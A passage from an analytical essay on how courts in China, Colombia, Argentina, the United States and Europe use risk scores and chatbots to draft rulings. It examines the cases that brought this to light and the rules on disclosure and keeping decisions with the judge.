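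Court presidents have their own reasons to act on an alert. Fan writes in *院庭长审判监管权的机制与动因* (2025) ("How and why court presidents supervise trials") that presidents use supervision to divide the court's performance targets among individual cases and to tie the results to personnel decisions. Since 2023 the court system has also promoted review by senior judges before judgments are issued, according to Fan's *审判管理的运行体系和制度逻辑* (2025) ("The workings and logic of trial management").

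A judge who thinks the software's prediction is worthless may still follow it to avoid a conversation with the court's president. This resembles Albright's blame theory, except that the blame comes from superiors instead of the public. This pressure might also last longer than the influence of Virginia's ticked box, which judges could ignore without consequences for themselves. Stern, Liebman and colleagues caution in *Automating Fairness?* that enthusiasm for governing by algorithm could be intertwined with attacks on the authority of judges.

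Fan's account of incentives is persuasive, but it rests on policy documents and theory rather than interviews or sentencing data. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) interviewed 51 judges for *法官工作时间贫困感的前因及其司法决策后果的质性探究* ("Why judges feel short of time and how it affects their decisions") and found that heavy appraisal targets, a wide range of duties and too few staff left judges chronically short of time. This gives Fan some support, but the study was not about AI, so it confirms that appraisal puts pressure on judges but not that alerts change their sentences.

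### Equal treatment and the authority of averages

Courts are officially meant to treat like cases alike, which is a good reason to compare sentences. Wu (2021), in *量刑自由裁量权的边界* ("The limits of sentencing discretion"), analysed nearly 50,000 Beijing judgments for theft, fraud, robbery, intentional injury and causing traffic accidents. Differences between judges explained 5% to 11% of the variation in sentences. Most judges stayed close to common practice, but a few departed from it markedly, some of them for several offences. Wu wants courts to identify these judges and correct their deviations, and his results support that better than they support an alert on every draft.

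In *刑事案件“同案同判”的理性审视* ("A rational look at 'same case, same judgment'"), Zhou (2020) objects that no two cases are identical and that mechanically requiring equal results rules out reasonable differences along with arbitrary ones. He accepts a different sentence if it is still proportionate to the crime.

A more basic difficulty is that an average describes what judges did without justifying it. Wang gives the example of the 2011 English riots, when courts passed unusually severe sentences to deter others and the appeal court approved. A model trained on those judgments would carry that severity into its predictions for later cases. Wang also points out that software can make sentences more consistent while making them less just.

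An invented example shows how an average can become a rule. Suppose 100 past sentences for one kind of theft are spread evenly between 10 and 30 months, and the software flags any draft sentence outside the middle 80%, which runs from 12 to 28 months. Judges respond to every alert by imposing the average, 20 months. When the software learns from the next 100 sentences, the middle 80% narrows to between 14 and 26 months, and after another round to between 16 and 24. A sentence of 27 months, which would not have been flagged at the start, now triggers an alert, although nobody has argued that it is too severe. This happens only if the court feeds new judgments back into the software and judges change their sentences in response to alerts, but both are plausible where supervisors act on the alerts.

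It is also hard to check whether a flagged sentence is wrong. *人工智能辅助法官决策研究* ("AI assistance for judges' decisions") describes a method of detecting deviant sentences with a neural network and 460,486 published judgments. The standard was the consensus in those same judgments, and legal experts examined two of the flagged cases.

Comparing similar cases may not make sentences equal across the country. Jiang and Sun (2024), in *司法正义的区差规律* ("Regional differences in judicial justice"), note that the supreme court's 2020 rules limit the search for similar cases to the court's own judgments and those from the same province. They also find that judges in richer areas regard a crime involving the same sum as less harmful. Two thieves who stole the same amount in different provinces could therefore get different sentences, both normal by local standards.

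### Indifference and working backwards

No published study appears to measure how often Chinese judges change a sentence after an alert. The best evidence on how they treat similar cases concerns "guiding cases", which the supreme court publishes and judges are supposed to refer to. Lu (2022), in *论背离指导性案例及其限制* ("On departing from guiding cases"), reports that in many cases courts do not refer to them. Some judges follow them, some explain why their own case is different, some depart from them and others ignore them. If judges can ignore cases that the supreme court has chosen, they can presumably ignore a list from a search engine, at least when no alert goes to the court's president.

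Wang describes a criticism that some judges settle on a sentence by feel and then work backwards through the guidelines until the figures fit. He thinks this is tolerable if the sentence has a legal basis and passes the check. But the written calculation then looks like the reasoning that led to the sentence when it is not. A judge could treat a predicted range the same way, choosing adjustments that bring the draft sentence just inside it.

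### Shenzhen's drafting system

Since 2024, Chinese courts have also had software that generates text. Shenzhen's intermediate court introduced a system in June of that year. The supreme court launched a legal language model, Faxin, late that year, as Caixin Global reported in *Legal Professionals See a Case for AI, but It's Not Ironclad* (2025).

Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, describe how Shenzhen's judges work with a large language model. The judge makes an initial decision, the model generates reasons for it, and the judge revises those reasons into the final judgment. Liu and Li think this pattern is typical and will remain stable.

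Here the judge decides the case and the model writes the justification, which is almost the reverse of what Simoncini predicted. Deciding first should protect the judge from anchoring on the model's answer. But the judge is less likely to notice that the decision lacks a ground, because a model told to justify it will probably supply something plausible.

The judge may also see some of the software's output before making the initial decision. An account of the system on the website of the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) describes software that analyses the facts and key issues during the trial, when a judge could follow the analysis on a screen.

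There appear to be no published figures on how much judges change the drafts, which is the most important thing to know about this system. The court could probably produce them by comparing the stored drafts with the final judgments. Figures on how often judges delete a ground, add a fact or change the outcome would be more useful than a count of changed words, since a judge can reword every sentence and leave a bad argument in place.

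The published figures concern speed. According to *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026), the court reported an average of 744 cases per judge in 2025, 249 more than in 2024. That is about three cases every working day, which leaves little time to check the reasoning in each draft. The size of the increase is uncertain. The academy's page gives a usual caseload of nearly 600 a year, which would make the rise about a quarter instead of a half. The system was also running for half of 2024, so that year is a poor baseline.

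Shenzhen's court nevertheless expects courts in dozens of other cities to adopt the system. In Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026), the lawyer Li Bin calls for detailed guidelines on AI in court and wants judges to review the details of a case themselves, not rely only on AI summaries. The supreme court's rule that AI may not decide in the judge's place does not require such a review, so a judge who decides first and then signs the model's reasons almost unread has complied with it.

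## Colombia, Argentina and the United States: rulings drafted with chatbots

Judges in Shenzhen draft rulings with software that their court introduced and promotes. In many other countries, judges and their staff began using public chatbots on their own initiative, sometimes without telling anyone. Unlike a risk score, which the judge still has to explain, a chatbot can also write the explanation.

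*The Judicial Duty to State Reasons in the Age of Automation* (Hendrickx, 2024) describes several early examples of courts using chatbots. An Indian judge used ChatGPT to help justify refusing bail to a man accused of assault and murder. A Dutch court asked it factual questions to calculate damages, and a judge of the English Court of Appeal had it write part of a judgment. In a UNESCO survey that Hendrickx cites, 6% to 9% of the judges, from more than 90 countries, said they used a chatbot for work daily or weekly.

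### The Cartagena ruling and the order of events

In January 2023 Juan Manuel Padilla, a labour judge in Cartagena, Colombia, had to decide whether an autistic boy's health insurer must cover his therapies and transport without charging the family fees. The case was an appeal in a *tutela*, a fast procedure for protecting fundamental rights, and Padilla upheld a ruling in the family's favour. According to a bulletin from Colombia's constitutional court (Corte Constitucional, 2024), he also put legal questions to ChatGPT and copied the questions and answers into his reasons. One question was whether autistic children are exempt from paying for their therapies, and the answer was yes.

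Padilla named the program in the judgment. He explained that he used it to "extend the arguments" of the decision he had adopted, according to a guide to the case by the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024), which administers Colombia's courts.

The constitutional court chose the case for review to establish whether a judge or a machine had decided it. If ChatGPT had decided it instead of Padilla, the parties would have lost their right to a decision by a lawfully appointed judge. In judgment T-323 of 2 August 2024, the Corte Constitucional (2024) found no breach of due process. It held that the software had not replaced the judge, because Padilla had reached his decision and given grounds for it before he used ChatGPT.

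The test is therefore whether the chatbot replaces the human reasoning that a judge's office requires. Judges may use one as long as it does not. This limit is sensible, but it is hard to check whether a judge reasoned before consulting the chatbot. The court could see the order in which Padilla presented his grounds, but a judge who had asked ChatGPT first could have written the same text. Padilla's openness makes his account more believable. The purpose of the chatbot's answers is also unclear, since a decision that already had sufficient grounds did not need them.

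The constitutional court also listed criteria for future use. Judges should make clear where they used AI and for what, verify the results and protect personal data. In October 2024 the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024) sent the judgment and its guide to everyone working in the courts, and that December it adopted national guidelines.

El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial* describes a later Colombian case, in which a man was on trial for sexual offences against a child under 14. Before the closing speeches, his lawyers found a draft conviction in the electronic case file. It assessed the evidence, imposed 18 years in prison and showed signs of having been written with AI. The Supreme Court overturned a decision by the high court in Cali and upheld the man's rights to due process and an impartial trial. The court would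 probably have objected just as strongly to a handwritten draft, because a judge should not assess the evidence before the parties have finished arguing about it.

### The line left in the Esquel conviction

The best-documented case comes from Esquel, a town in the Argentine province of Chubut. On 4 June 2025 a judge sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for breaking into a flat and taking 2,000 pesos and 400 US dollars. The main evidence was footage from neighbours' cameras, and an expert's comparison of the images with photographs of the man. A police officer said he recognised him in the footage. The defence objected that it had seen no formal record of how the police had copied the footage, and that the expert's report was dated later than the examination date it had been given.

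In point IV of his judgment, the judge rejected both objections. The line "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste" appeared directly above that point.

The defence appealed without mentioning this line. Three judges of the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel came across it while checking the reasons. In *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), decided on 15 October, they unanimously annulled the conviction on their own initiative and ordered a new trial before a different judge. They declined to rule on the two objections themselves, because the defendant would then have lost his right to have a higher court review the answer.

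Chubut's courts already had rules on chatbots. The Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut's *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2025) took effect that April. They allow judges to use generative AI for drafting, but require a person to check every result and forbid judges to delegate decisions. Judge Martín Zacchino therefore thought that the stray line was not enough to annul the conviction. He and his colleagues relied on what the line revealed when they read it together with the rest of the judgment:

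- The trial judge had not disclosed which chatbot he used, what he asked it or what information he gave it.
- He had used it on a point that decided whether the main evidence was valid.
- The text contained the names of the defendant, a police officer and the expert, so he had probably not removed personal data as the rules required.
- The chatbot had delivered the text without citations, so readers could not check its sources.
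- He had signed the judgment with the line still in it, so he could not have reviewed it properly.

Formally, the appeal judges annulled the conviction because its reasons were defective. But the trial judge did give reasons in point IV, writing that the defence had not shown how the missing records harmed it, and that experts often date a report later than the examination. A court that applied the formal duty to give reasons would probably have accepted these reasons. Zacchino himself conceded that the decision might have been reasoned.

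The decisive problem was that nobody could tell whether the chatbot had only tidied the trial judge's text or had devised the legal answer. Judge Hernán Dal Verme found the reasons defective because he regarded grounds of unknown origin as mere assertion, which Chubut's code of criminal procedure does not accept as reasoning. Judge Carina Estefanía went further and thought the trial judge had probably delegated the decision.

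Point IV also had faults that did not depend on who had written it. It described the footage as played at the trial, but the prosecution had never played it. The trial judge wrote that he had treated the evidence as valid for the assessment "in the following pages". Estefanía took this to suggest that he had weighed the evidence before deciding whether he could use it. If the appeal judges had rested the annulment on these two faults, their ruling would have been much harder to attack.

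### Why the province's highest court reversed the annulment

The prosecutors appealed, and on 13 March 2026 five judges of the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut reversed the annulment in *Provincia del Chubut c/ PAYALEF, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. They held that an appeal court reviews the reasons a judge states, not how the judge produced them. A judge's deliberation is secret, so judges do not have to list the books, conversations or software that helped them. The directives on AI are binding, and a judge who breaks them breaches a duty of office, but that alone does not invalidate a judgment. Annulment requires a substantial violation of a constitutional guarantee or concrete harm to a party, and the court found neither.

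The case went back to the Esquel appeal court, where a new panel must decide the defence's original objections. The panel cannot annul the conviction over the chatbot again. Infobae's *Lo que la inteligencia artificial no puede automatizar* (2026) described the case as back with that court in late September, and no decision by the new panel appears to have been published. La Nación's *The judge in Esquel who used Chat to draft a sentence* (2025) reported that the trial judge would face an investigation.

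There is a good argument for the reversal. The appeal judges had in effect punished a slip, since the same judgment with one line deleted would have stood. The annulment would also have forced witnesses to testify again and prevented the prosecution from showing the footage it had failed to play the first time.

But under the highest court's rule, the defendant must show that the chatbot caused him harm, while the judge need not disclose what the chatbot did. Dal Verme had asked whether the chatbot had information about the man's earlier convictions and whether this had affected its answer on the validity of the evidence, but only the judge could say. This is close to the impossible proof that Simoncini described for defendants who suspect that a judge decided on a score alone. *Listo para copiar y pegar*, an opinion piece in Diario Río Negro, mostly explains the reversal but still asks what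 should happen if AI really does influence the reasoning or introduces a bias.

The secrecy of deliberation is also a doubtful basis for the rule. It protects judges from having to account for their doubts, their reading and their conversations with colleagues. But the chatbot's text was no longer part of the judge's private thinking once he pasted it into a public judgment as his reasons for rejecting the defence's objections.

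### Two American orders and the letters to the Senate

In June 2025 Julien Neals, a US federal judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a shareholders' lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. Before any appeal, a lawyer for the company wrote to him that the opinion attributed quotations to cases that did not contain them and got the outcomes of other cases wrong. Neals withdrew the opinion in July.

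That same month Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools and universities. His order named parties who were not in the lawsuit and quoted words that were not in the law. The state's lawyers asked him to clarify it, and he replaced it with a corrected version that still blocked the law.

Neither judge mentioned AI at first. In October Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked them both about it. Neals replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the rules of his chambers and the law school. Wingate replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public documents in the case. Both wrote that the drafts had gone onto the public record before the usual checks.

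This explanation answers the charge that a machine decided the case, but it is also an admission that the court issued a ruling with legal force before the judge's chambers had finished checking it, which is nearly as serious. The software was only part of the failure, because an intern could have misquoted a case without software, and the same missing check would have let the error through.

Neals has since put his ban on such use into writing. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review each draft and has staff attach printed copies of the cited cases. With the printouts, reviewers should catch invented quotations, but they will not be able to tell whether a chatbot chose the argument that the real cases support.

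The federal courts' central administration issued interim guidance on 31 July 2025, days after both judges withdrew their rulings. It permits AI but warns judges and staff not to let AI decide cases. Under the guidance, they should verify AI output and consider whether to disclose that they used it. Individual courts may adopt stricter rules.

In the Esquel ruling, Estefanía cited Neals's opinion as a foreign example of invented precedents. She said she had found no earlier case of a judge using an AI assistant to develop the reasons for a decision, although Padilla had done so openly more than two years before.

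### Reasons written for a decision already made

The Colombian court treated the chatbot as harmless because the judge used it after deciding. The Esquel case shows the difficulty with relying on that order. The trial judge announced his verdict aloud before he issued the written judgment, so he too may have decided first and consulted the chatbot later. Dal Verme checked whether the record of the oral verdict could make up for the doubtful text, and found that the judge had said only that he considered the evidence valid, without explaining why. The record therefore establishes only that he had a decision, whereas Padilla, on the constitutional court's reading, had both a decision and grounds for it before he used ChatGPT.

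The reasons a judge writes to defend a decision already made may differ from the ones that led to it. Judges often reach a view at the hearing and write it up later, and few people consider this dishonest.

Writing out the reasons can still change the outcome, because it tests the decision. Suppose a judge plans to reject a claim as late, but while explaining why, she finds that the time limit started later than she had assumed, so the claim was in time. American judges say that such an opinion "won't write". Writing is a test only if the judge can fail to justify her decision. If she has a model write the justification, as Shenzhen's judges do, she may never check the date. Losing this test is worse than any invented citation, and readers can't detect the loss from the text.

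One defence of chatbot drafting is that judges have never written everything themselves. Clerks draft opinions for many American judges, who then edit and sign them, and courts use templates for routine rulings. Chubut's highest court reasoned similarly when it counted software among the ordinary aids to a judge's thinking. A judge who corrects a chatbot's draft line by line may well do more of the reasoning than one who glances at a clerk's draft and signs it.

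The comparison with clerks and templates has limits, however. A clerk has usually read the file and can tell the judge if the argument does not work. The judge can also ask why the draft cites a case and get an answer from the person who put it there. A chatbot asked the same question may produce a new justification unrelated to how it wrote the draft. Lawyers know the standard template paragraphs and can object that a judge has applied one without looking at the facts. Chatbot text is harder to recognise because it is tailored to the case and includes the right names and dates.

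Although judges have traditionally delegated some work, Chubut's code of criminal procedure forbids them to delegate judicial functions to their staff and invalidates the resulting acts. Zacchino considered whether an employee had written the stray line for the judge, which he thought would have been more serious than using a chatbot. He ruled this out partly because the line was in the neutral Spanish typical of chatbots. It would be odd if judges could delegate to a chatbot the functions they may not delegate to their staff.

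Hendrickx finds that generative AI can strengthen the legitimacy of judgments as well as weaken it. The Esquel judge had promised simple language so that the accused could follow and challenge his decision. Chatbots are good at producing such language, and there is little wrong with a judge using one to make his own reasons clearer. But a reader of the finished text cannot tell whether the chatbot clarified the judge's reasons or supplied them.

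### What gave each draft away

| Ruling | What the software apparently supplied | How it came to light | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartagena, 2023 | Answers to legal questions | The judge disclosed it in the judgment | Constitutional court found no breach |
| Esquel, 2025 | Wording, and perhaps reasoning, of one part | A line from the chatbot remained in the text | Appeal court annulled the conviction; highest court reversed the annulment |
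| New Jersey, 2025 | Legal research | A lawyer noticed false quotations | Judge withdrew the opinion |
| Mississippi, 2025 | Help with an early draft | State lawyers noticed errors about parties and the law | Judge replaced the order |
| Cali | Parts or all of a draft conviction | The defence found it before the trial had ended | Supreme Court upheld the defendant's rights |

No court in these cases recognised a chatbot's work from the quality of the argument. Estefanía and Zacchino both admitted that the appeal court would not have established that the judge had used AI without the leftover line. A fluent draft with real citations and no stray text would almost certainly go unnoticed on appeal.

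The Esquel text cited nothing, so it contained no false citations like those that exposed the American orders. Dal Verme suspected that the judge had asked for a version without citations so that the writing would look like his own. The judge may equally have wanted to avoid invented precedents.

The known incidents therefore come mostly from careless users and are poor evidence of how common the practice is. Newer tools can check citations against a database, so such incidents may become rarer even if judges don't write more of their own reasons.

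An appeal court can still catch errors of substance. The claim that the prosecution had played the footage was false whether a judge or a chatbot wrote it. The defence had complained at the appeal hearing that nobody had shown the footage, and the new panel in Esquel can examine this complaint without asking about chatbots. Perfil's *Cuando la IA dicta sentencia* recounts a similar case from 2026, in which the appeal court in Azul, also in Argentina, annulled a family court's decision because it rested on false citations. To annul a decision for such errors, a court doesn't need to establish how the text was produced, because the errors are visible in the text.

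To find out more, an appeal court would need the judge's instructions to the chatbot and the drafts it produced. A court that provides its own software can store both, but it may have no record of what a judge types into a private account. Even stored drafts might not help a defendant in Chubut, where the highest court's reasoning seems to make them part of the judge's secret deliberation.

### Disclosure rules and routine use in 2026

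Courts disagree on whether judges must disclose that they used a chatbot. Colombia's constitutional court expects them to. In Argentina, the highest court of La Pampa province approved a protocol in 2026 requiring judges and officials to identify documents they prepared with AI, according to El Diario de La Pampa's *El STJ puso límites al uso de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Chubut's directives, as the Esquel judges quoted them, do not explicitly require this. Estefanía derived a duty to disclose from the principles of transparency and supervision, but the highest court then held that judges need not document their tools. The American guidance leaves disclosure to the user's judgment. Under the guidance for England and Wales, judges do not generally have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment.

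Disclosing the use of a chatbot can create trouble for a judge. Padilla disclosed that he had used ChatGPT and had to wait a year and a half for the constitutional court to uphold his ruling. A judge in Chubut who does not disclose chatbot use risks discipline if somebody finds out, but the judgment will probably stand. Self-interested judges will therefore disclose only where the rules give them a clear reason to. Hendrickx considers a stronger duty to give reasons and better training in AI as possible answers, and acknowledges that both have limits.

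Some courts now use AI routinely. In Río Negro, the province north of Chubut, the administrative courts prepared 3,461 of their 4,373 rulings (79%) with AI assistance in the first half of 2026, according to BarilocheOpina's *Río Negro* (2026). The judges remain responsible for the final decision, and "assistance" could range from filling in a standard form to drafting the whole ruling.

If four out of five rulings carry the same notice that AI helped to prepare them, a losing party learns almost nothing from it. The notice would be more useful if judges identified the passages the software drafted and stated whether they had decided on the grounds for the ruling beforehand. In Esquel, the defendant would then have known whether the judge had worked out his own answer to the objections about the footage and the expert's report.

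## European and Italian rules that reserve the decision to the judge

Courts in Colombia, Argentina and the United States created their disclosure rules in response to chatbots that judges or their staff were already using. In Europe, legislators have tried to settle in advance who makes the decision. Italy reserves it to the judge, the European Union restricts decisions that software makes alone, and France forbids courts to base certain judgments on a computed profile. Most of these rules protect the judge's role as decision-maker, but few affect what the judge has to write.

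### The software that assigned Italy's teachers

Non-exclusivity entered Italian case law through a dispute over how teachers were assigned to schools. A 2015 reform left the education ministry with a huge number of requests for posts and transfers, and a private company wrote a program to assign teachers according to the legal criteria. The teachers' union Gilda-Unams asked to see the source code, but the ministry refused, arguing that the code was not an administrative document and that copyright protected it.

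The administrative court for Lazio, the region around Rome, ordered disclosure in 2017. According to Simoncini, the court reasoned that the program in practice decided where each teacher went, so it was part of the procedure that teachers had a right to inspect. The court did not think it mattered that teachers and officials could not read code, because they could ask somebody who could. It added in passing that the ministry could use such a program only because the law left it no discretion over the assignments.

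In 2018 the same section of the court went much further, holding that even perfect software can never fully replace the inquiry of a human official, who must remain in charge of the procedure. It relied partly on the statutory duty to give reasons for administrative decisions. In the court's view, giving reasons can require weighing people's interests against each other, which only a human mind can do.

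The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, was more open to software. In April 2019 it accepted that automation could make administration faster and more impartial, provided that the authority can explain the algorithm and a court can review it. That December it allowed algorithms in discretionary decisions too, on three conditions. The people affected must be able to understand the algorithm's logic, it must not be the only basis for the decision, and it must not discriminate. Simoncini had set out the same three principles earlier that year, and the court described non-exclusivity in almost his words, as a human contribution able to check, validate or refute the automatic decision. It did not address his objection that the principle fails if people rarely depart from that decision.

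The objection matters because the court's wording requires only that an official be able to refute an assignment. An official who approves a thousand assignments without reading them still meets that condition, and a signature is usually enough to suggest that it was met.

Simoncini also contrasts the Lazio ruling with *Loomis*. The Wisconsin court let the formula stay secret because the score only supported the decision, while the Lazio court made the ministry reveal the code because the program made the decision. Together, the two rulings would let an authority keep its software secret by describing it as decision support. If the software then settles most cases in practice, the person affected gets neither a human decision nor an explanation of the automated one. The Council of State's rule avoids this problem because it requires the algorithm to be intelligible in every case.

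These rulings bind public authorities and apply to judges only by analogy. To comply with non-exclusivity, a judge would have to name at least one ground besides the score. Wisconsin already requires roughly the same, and almost any case file contains such a ground.

### Article 15 of Law 132/2025

Italy's first general statute on AI, Law 132/2025, took effect in October 2025. Under Article 15, wherever AI is used in judicial work, the magistrate alone takes every decision on interpreting and applying the law, on assessing facts and evidence, and on issuing the ruling. (In Italy "magistrate" covers both judges and prosecutors.)

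Article 15 is broader than non-exclusivity because it also covers the steps leading to the outcome. Suppose a judge lets a program determine which of two witnesses is credible and then chooses the sentence personally. The judge has respected non-exclusivity, because the program is not the only basis for the sentence, but has still delegated an assessment of evidence that Article 15 reserves to the judge. The article does not specify how anyone would detect this, and it does not require the judge to mention the software in the judgment.

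The Italian judge De Robbio (2026), in *L'intelligenza artificiale e il lavoro del giudice* ("Artificial intelligence and the judge's work"), tries to turn the article into a usable test. Italian courts do not convict someone of belonging to a mafia organisation on a single informer's account, but a second informer's account can count as corroboration. De Robbio imagines one judge who tells an AI system to search the file, pick out the defendants whom two informers accuse, and write their convictions, and a more cautious judge who asks only for the list of names. In his view, either decision remains human as long as the judge adds legal reasoning that a reader can reconstruct from the judgment, rather than passively copying the result.

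Under this test, a judge who relies on accusations from two informers would have to explain in the judgment why each is credible and whether the second had heard the first one's story before telling his own. These written reasons would be the evidence that the judge has respected Article 15, much as Simoncini proposed for non-exclusivity.

De Robbio immediately acknowledges the weakness of his own test, which is that the system Italy's justice ministry provides to judges can already write the passage that simulates this reasoning. He anticipates the reply that lazy judges have always copied from old judgments. He argues that copying at least required them to read what they copied, whereas they can now receive a finished judgment without reading it or opening the file. He slightly overstates the difference, since people can paste without reading, but he is right that the test depends on reasons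 taking effort to produce. An appeal court could still catch a generated passage that gets the informers' statements wrong, but if the passage was accurate, the court could not tell that the judge had never considered it.

Longo (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale generativa e giustizia* ("Generative artificial intelligence and justice"), argues that the Italian Constitution itself requires humans to make judicial decisions and that no gain in efficiency can justify limiting this requirement. If so, Article 15 only declares what was already the law, and parliament could not abolish the principle by repealing the article. Longo is a constitutional lawyer who has written several works with Simoncini, so their views are not independent.

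Longo also draws on the American legal scholar Jack Balkin, who observed that people hand over particular tasks to machines, not whole roles. The judge keeps the role while software takes over the search for precedents, then the summary of the evidence, then the first draft. This is the difficulty with Article 15, because it protects the role, and a judge can keep the role after giving away most of the work. Longo asks what can guarantee that human supervision will not gradually become a formality, and he doesn't think legislation alone can.

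### Who configures the judges' software

Article 15 gives the justice ministry power to regulate AI for organising the courts and simplifying judicial work. Until Italy has fully implemented the EU's AI Act, the ministry also authorises all testing and use of AI in court offices, after consulting the national AI authorities. De Robbio lists these as the agencies for digital administration and cybersecurity and the supervisors of banking, financial markets and insurance, none of which represents judges.

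He considers this a threat to judicial independence because a ministry can influence judgments without giving anyone an order. Somebody has to choose which precedents a research tool treats as relevant. If the tool leaves out rulings that depart from the dominant line of the Court of Cassation, the case law will look unanimous to a judge, who may sincerely believe he reached the conclusion himself. The lawyers will not notice either, since they cannot see the selection criteria. Rules about who takes the final decision would not prevent this. The judge would have to disclose which tool produced the list of precedents, and somebody else would have to test what it leaves out.

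Italy's High Council of the Judiciary, the self-governing body of judges and prosecutors, responded quickly. It was concerned that it should have a part in preparing the systems, and De Robbio shares that concern. In its recommendations of October 2025, the council also steers judges away from public chatbots and towards authorised tools. This would keep case files out of private accounts and could preserve a record of the software's output, but it would also make judges more dependent on how the ministry configures the software.

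De Robbio also fears that departing from the software could one day count as a disciplinary offence. He points to a trend he sees towards stricter discipline that extends to the content of rulings, but he cites no case in which this has happened. The fear is speculative for Italy, although Chinese court presidents can already receive alerts about unusual sentences, which give them a similar means of pressure. His point about workload is better supported. Italian courts were under pressure to clear their backlogs by June 2026 to meet targets attached to EU recovery money, and in 2025 the government offered judges pay and career benefits for closing other courts' old cases. The ministry was supplying drafting software in the same months.

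### When a credit score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. The article has exceptions for explicit consent, contracts and decisions that a statute authorises. Simoncini finds these exceptions so wide that he wonders when the rule applies at all. The word "solely" seemed to narrow the rule further, because an organisation could avoid it by having a person approve the result.

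The Court of Justice of the European Union made that way of avoiding the rules harder in the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay and sends the score to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough outline of the method but kept the weights secret. It argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

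The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said banks almost always refused a loan when the score was poor. The judges also wanted to close a gap that would arise if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. The agency could then decline to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know the formula. Eric Loomis had faced the same problem in Wisconsin, where a judge sentenced him but only the company knew the formula.

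To apply this reasoning to a hypothetical case, suppose a family court receives a private company's scores for the risk that a parent will neglect a child, and one of its judges has not departed from these scores in three years. The scoring is fully automated, the consequences for the parent are serious, and the judge appears to draw strongly on the score. On the face of it, the company has made an automated decision, which is unlawful unless an exception applies, such as a statute that allows it and provides safeguards.

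Proof is probably the hardest of several obstacles. Even if the judge always agreed with the score, that would not prove the judge relied on it, since most bail decisions in Dane County matched the recommendation even when nobody in court had seen it. The parent also has only one case and no access to the judge's record in the others. Hendrickx, writing about the same provision, thinks one could argue that a decision is solely automated if people rarely deviate from the recommendation, but she notes that this depends entirely on how the judge works in practice.

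The conditions in which a judge worked may be easier to prove than the judge's state of mind. European data protection authorities require meaningful human involvement, by someone with the authority and competence to change the result. Scholars add factors such as the time available, access to information and the reviewer's liability. A parent's lawyer could show, for example, that the judge had four minutes for the case and no copy of the social worker's notes. A court might still answer that the judge's involvement was meaningful, even if the outcome always matches the score, because a judge, unlike a bank clerk, hears both sides and must respond to their main arguments.

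Criminal courts fall under a separate EU directive of 2016, which has a similar rule against solely automated decisions. The Court of Justice does not appear to have applied *SCHUFA* to a judge under either law.

Even a complete victory would have a limited effect on the judgment, because the duties would fall mainly on whoever produced the score. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that the explanation must be intelligible to a layperson, so handing over a formula is not enough. It must set out which personal data the system used and how it used them, and may need to show whether different data would have led to a different result. The parent might learn, for example, that two changes of address had raised the score from medium to high. That would help, because a lawyer could then argue that the moves were harmless. The judge would have to answer that argument if it could change the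 outcome, but if nobody raised it, he could give the same reasons as he would have without the explanation.

### What the AI Act asks of courts

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) treats AI largely as a product whose maker must control its risks. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a concrete case (point 8(a)). The preamble excludes ancillary work, such as anonymising judgments, from this category and states that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity".

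The duties for these systems do not apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law, the digital omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The delay will probably also prolong the Italian justice ministry's interim power to authorise court software, which lasts until the AI Act is fully implemented. De Robbio, writing in February 2026, expected full implementation in about a year.

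Three provisions come closest to the judge's reasons:

| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires | What the judge has to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Mainly the maker of a high-risk system | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias | Nothing |
| Article 86 | Whoever uses a high-risk system to make a decision | A clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the affected person asks | An explanation, though not necessarily in the judgment |
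| Article 50(4) | Whoever publishes AI-generated text on matters of public interest | Disclosure, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility | A notice, unless the exception applies |

The Act may not cover the older risk scores at all. Its definition of AI requires that a system infer from its input how to produce an output, and the preamble excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. De Robbio thinks the definition is too general to use. It clearly covers a language model that drafts judgments and almost certainly does not cover Virginia's checklist of points, while VioGén and COMPAS are somewhere in between. The Act may therefore cover the drafting tools about which least is known but not some of the scores that researchers have studied for twenty years.

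Hendrickx asks whether point 8(a) covers only systems that help with both research and applying the law, or also those that help with just one. The answer would decide whether it covers a search engine for precedents. A maker can also avoid the high-risk duties by declaring that its listed system poses no significant risk. This exemption excludes systems that profile people, so a company could not use it for a system that scores a defendant's dangerousness.

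Article 14 is one of the few statutory provisions that name automation bias. It requires the maker to enable users to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output, particularly where the system gives recommendations to a human decision-maker. Awareness is a weak remedy, since students in Skitka's flight experiment over-relied on the automation even after being warned. A maker could do more by linking each statement to the page of the file that supports it, as the assistant for debt cases in Los Angeles did, or by hiding the score until the judge has recorded a provisional view. The article permits such designs but doesn't require them.

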